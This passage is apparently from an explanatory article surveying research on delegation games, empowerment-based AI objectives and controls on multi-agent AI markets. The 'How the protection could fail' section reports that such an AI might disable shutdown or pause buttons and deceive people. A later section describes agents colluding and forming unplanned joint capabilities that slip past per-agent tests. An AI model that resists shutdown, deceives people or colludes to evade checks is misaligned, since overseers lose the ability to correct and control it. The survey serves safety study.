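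No agent in this experiment was malicious, and none lost anything permanently by trusting the wrong partner. Ana has more reason to be careful, because she can end up with nothing if Ben cheats. The experiment also had no comparison group of agents that ignored their dependence networks, so it provides evidence about how choosy an agent should be, but little about how much the agents gained from being able to find partners at all.

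### Checking whose interests agents serve

Better matchmaking does not help users whose agents pursue the wrong goals, or users whose own goals conflict. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates these problems. In a delegation game, each user hands all decisions to their own agent, and the agents then deal with each other.

In their example, two self-driving cars can each take the motorway or a road along the beach. Each cell gives the first car's payoff, then the second's.

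| | Second car: motorway | Second car: beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **First car: motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car: beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they split up, the car on the motorway gets 6 and the other gets 2, so better cooperation can raise the average from 3 to 4. No agreement can raise it to 6, because both cars want the motorway to themselves and only one can have it. Even if they agree to split up, they still have to settle which of them gets the motorway.

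The coco value also separates shared from opposed interests, but it uses only one set of payoffs. A delegation game has two, because an agent's goals can differ from those of the person it acts for. For example, a self-driving car may optimize for speed while its passenger wants a view of the sea. Sourbut and colleagues measure four things, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it compares |
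|---|---|
| **Individual alignment** | An agent's preferences with its own user's |
| **Individual capability** | An agent's result with the best and worst it could get, given what the others do |
| **Collective alignment** | Each agent's preferences with what is best for all the agents together |
| **Collective capability** | The group's result with what selfish agents would get and the best it could achieve |

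Individual alignment is calculated from ratings of the possible outcomes:

individual alignment = 1 − ½ × the distance between the user's and the agent's rescaled ratings

Suppose a passenger rates three routes 2, 1 and 0, and the car rates the same routes 2, 0 and 1. To measure alignment as Sourbut and colleagues did in their experiments, we subtract the average from each set of ratings and rescale both sets to the same size. The distance between them is then 1, so their alignment is 0.5. Identical preferences would score 1 and exactly opposite ones 0. Doubling the car's ratings would not change the score, because the car would still prefer the same routes.

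If the second car takes the motorway, the first can get 2 or 3. If the first chooses by tossing a coin, it gets 2.5 on average, halfway between its worst and best results, so its individual capability is 0.5. Collective capability works similarly for the group. Competent but selfish cars average 3, and the best possible average is 4, so cars that average 3.5 have a collective capability of 0.5.

Collective alignment is the most useful of the four measures for someone who thinks cooperation only redistributes power. It is 1 if all the agents have the same preferences and 0 in any constant-sum game. The two cars score about 0.35, so their situation is closer to pure conflict than to pure common interest. A designer can use collective alignment to check how far the redistribution view fits a particular system.

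Sourbut and colleagues then prove a limit on how much the users can lose, compared with the best average result available to them:

users' loss ≤ loss from misaligned agents + loss from agents' mistakes + loss from failed cooperation + a correction for scale

The correction is needed because agents with perfect scores on individual alignment and both kinds of capability can still produce a worse total for their users. Suppose two agents choose between plans by adding up the values they report for their users. One plan is worth 3 to Ana and nothing to Ben, and the other is worth 4 to Ben and nothing to Ana. If Ana's agent doubles all the values it reports for her, her plan counts as 6 and the agents choose it. Her agent is still perfectly aligned with her, since doubling the numbers doesn't change her preferences. But the users get a total of 3 instead of 4, and Ana gains at Ben's expense.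 When agents cooperate this way, users have a reason to want an agent that exaggerates.

Sourbut and colleagues show that in some games, users miss out on nearly everything they could have gained when their agents act selfishly, even if every agent is competent and perfectly aligned with its own user. In other games, tiny mistakes by each agent add up to a disaster for the group.

To test how much each measure matters, the researchers generated random games with about ten possible outcomes, varying one measure at a time and holding the other three at 0.9. Users did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy in such small games. When the agents' goals conflicted strongly, users did badly even when the other measures were close to ideal. The pattern was similar in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the theorem's limit became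 less precise.

In practice, a designer would have to estimate these measures from the agents' behaviour. In simulations, alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. To judge capability, an observer needs to know what the agents could have achieved, which the observer may never see, and to watch them act both alone and together. All of these experiments used randomly generated payoffs, so they don't show how well the measures would work with AI agents that trade for real people. The theorem concerns the users' average result, but a designer worried about redistribution would want to know what each user gets.

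### Protecting people who have little power

People's average power can stay the same or rise even when one family takes over the irrigation and nine others lose out. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes giving AI the goal of increasing people's power, with the most weight on those who have least, so that such losses count heavily.

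It would not try to guess what anybody actually wants. For each person, it considers a wide range of possible goals and estimates the chance that the person would reach each one, allowing for human mistakes and for what other people are likely to do. It then combines these chances:

a person's effective number of goals = the sum of (chance of reaching each goal)²

Squaring the chances rewards reliability. Someone who can certainly reach either of two goals scores 1² + 1² = 2. Someone who can choose among four goals, each with a 50% chance of success, scores only 4 × 0.5² = 1. To combine the scores of different people, the AI adds up their reciprocals. "Shortfall" here is a plain name for the result:

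shortfall = 1 ÷ first person's score + 1 ÷ second person's score + …

A smaller shortfall is better. The AI considers future shortfalls as well as the present one and gives extra weight to the worst periods. The table shows the formula applied to the ten irrigating families, assuming each family is certain to reach any of the goals within its power.

| | Total goals | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| **Before irrigation, every family can reach 3** | 30 | 3.33 |
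| **One family can reach 25 and the others 2 each** | 43 | 4.54 |
| **One family can reach 24 and the others 4 each** | 60 | 2.29 |

An AI with this goal would oppose the scheme in the middle row, even though that scheme raises the total. It would support the scheme in the bottom row, even though one family's share of the total rises from 10% to 40%. The formula protects people from having little power in absolute terms, but it doesn't prevent others from getting far ahead of them.

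The protection is strongest for a person's last choice. Taking away one of somebody's last two options raises the shortfall by a half. Giving a million more options to another person who has two would reduce it by slightly less than a half, so the AI would refuse the trade. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive this kind of formula from a list of conditions, including that adding an all-powerful person to the population should leave the total unchanged. They accept that such strong concern for the powerless may seem extreme, but defend it by analogy with basic individual rights.

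One sensible consequence of the formulas is that an AI would limit how many options it gives people, because they make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. An AI that simply maximized the number of options would give them endless menus. In one example, a person with a certain level of accuracy picks the right option 88% of the time from a menu of two, 60% from a menu of six and 28% from a menu of 20. Their effective number of goals is then 1.55, 2.13 and 1.57, so the AI would offer about six options.

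For similar reasons, the AI would sometimes ask people to confirm an order. If people make mistakes 10% of the time and lose a little from every delay, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives a score of 0.89 for obeying immediately, 0.96 for asking for confirmation once, and slightly less than 0.96 for asking twice. The AI would also tend to divide money equally between two people, unless a larger sum gave its owner disproportionately more power.

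In their 2025 experiment, a simulated AI shared a small grid with one simulated person, who could not get through a locked door. The AI did not know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the goal can produce helpful behaviour in a simple setting. But the experiment included only one person, so it could not test how the AI would divide power among people, which is the part of the proposal that deals with concentration of power.

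Yang and colleagues came closer to such a test in their experiments with a user and a bystander. They trained an assistant to increase the equally weighted sum of the two people's empowerment. In 52% of the 106 grids where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. A simple sum also protects people less than Heitzig and Potham's formula, because one person's large gain can outweigh another's loss of their last remaining choice.

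### How the protection could fail

People might be unable to switch such an AI off. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the AI would usually let people pause it, but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed it. If people depended on the AI heavily enough, it might disable the pause button as well. An AI could therefore become harder to control by making itself very useful. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might break down or turn against people at any time, which would give it a reason to keep people less dependent on it.

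The AI's own power is not part of the total. If it did research and shared the results, it might gain more power than people did because it could understand far more of them. It might also deceive people about each other. For example, two people in a prisoner's dilemma could both do better if each wrongly believed that the other would copy their choice.

The results also depend on the AI's model of the world. If the model overestimates how well people cope with new technology, the AI may calculate that it is empowering them when it isn't. The choice of possible goals matters too, since an AI could appear to double somebody's power by dividing each of their goals into two. To limit the damage from such errors, Heitzig and Potham want the AI to choose actions with better scores more often, but not always the one with the best score. They also want independent researchers to look for ways the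 approach could fail.

Finally, the formula measures what individuals can do. An AI could weaken the three neighbours' joint power to lift a tree by making it harder for them to meet. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could also measure the power of every possible group, but a town of 30 people has more than a billion possible groups. They leave the question of how much power people have over each other for later work. The family that controls the water could threaten to cut it off, and the threat would affect the formula's result only to the extent that the AI expected it to reduce what the other families could do.

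### Limits on groups of agents

A designer can also restrict what agents do together, whatever each is trying to achieve. Suppose one agent can read medical records but cannot send messages outside a hospital, and another can send messages but cannot read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. Testing the agents one at a time would miss this joint power.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) addresses a much larger version of this problem. It argues that artificial general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents that can do together what none of them can do alone. Such agents need standard ways to find and call on each other's skills, which Sichman and Demazeau also wanted to provide. So the features that make cooperation productive could also create a powerful group that nobody designed or tested.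 Citing *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), the paper adds that agents may collude or fail to coordinate in ways that nobody could predict from each agent's own properties.

Under their proposal, agents could trade only inside a controlled market, with several layers of protection in case one fails. In the hospital example, the agent that reads records could contact the one that sends messages only through a monitored gateway. If a group of agents suddenly became more capable or used more computing power, the system would isolate it and limit its resources. Every agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. Agents might also have to put down a deposit before taking on risky work, and would lose it if they caused harm.

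Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a conflict between safety and usefulness. The market is valuable only if agents can affect the world outside it, but every channel to the outside is a possible leak. Requiring people to approve important actions can also become impractical. If agents propose 10,000 such actions an hour and each takes a person one minute to check, the system needs 167 people checking without a break.

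The evidence for such limits varies widely.

| Limit | Support so far |
|---|---|
| **Taxes, random audits, automatic suspensions and fading reputations** | Simulations, mainly with scripted agents |
| **Rules against collusion that the system enforces, instead of instructions to agents** | An experimental comparison |
| **One agent in charge of safety, with written requirements** | Experiments with teams of Claude models |
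| **Gateways between groups, caps on joint ability and detection of a patchwork AGI** | Arguments |

The second row refers to work by Pierucci and colleagues. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) reports that enforced rules suppressed collusion much better than instructions alone.

Aiersilan and Savitt themselves simulated the limits in the top row, using agents that included honest, opportunistic, deceptive and adversarial ones. Each deal had an estimated chance of being beneficial, and the researchers measured safety by how likely accepted deals were to be harmful. They report that strict rules reduced total welfare by over 40% without making the system safer. But the scenario with strict rules also had different payoffs and a larger share of troublesome agents than the baseline, so the comparison does not isolate the effect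 of the rules.

They also varied the penalty agents received for the harm their deals did to others. When the penalty was high, total welfare fell from 262 to −67, and accepted deals were as harmful as before. The payoff formula suggests why. With the baseline payoffs, a deal with a 70% chance of being beneficial is worth 1.1 to the two agents together and does 0.6 of expected harm to others, so it is worth making. Each agent gets 0.55 of that value. If each is penalized for all of the harm, it is counted twice and both agents lose 0.05. If each were penalized for half of it, both would still gain 0.25.

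The agents in this test also did not adapt to the charges. A tax on harm is meant to discourage harmful deals, which it cannot do if behavior stays the same. Some of the fall in welfare may also come from how welfare was counted, since the original total left out harm to others. Aiersilan and Savitt report better results when agents could adjust which deals they accepted. They also applied the system to language-model agents, which shows that it can technically run with them but not that the taxes would affect them in the same way.

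Designers worried about concentration may want reputations to fade, because an agent that is ahead can keep building trust capital. Under the strict rules, agents kept 85% of their reputation from one round to the next, so an agent that did nothing to renew it would have 44% left after five rounds. Newcomers could then catch up more easily, but honest agents would also have to keep proving themselves.

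*AgentCity* (2026) proposes a more elaborate institution, a constitution for an economy of agents, and sets out in advance what would count as failure. For example, the economy fails the sustainability test if its shared pool of resources stays above a minimum level in fewer than 70% of rounds. The plan is also to track how unequal the agents' reputations become and whether that inequality accompanies lower costs of governing them.

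Capping what a group can do requires a way to measure it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members could solve alone, and for clusters of agents that communicate heavily over long periods. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), another proposal for governing agent economies, lists such detection as something that still has to be built. Detection is difficult partly because a group's abilities can change without any change in its members. The forum teams, for instance, gained ability just by sharing notes. A better way of dividing up work could also take a group past its limit.
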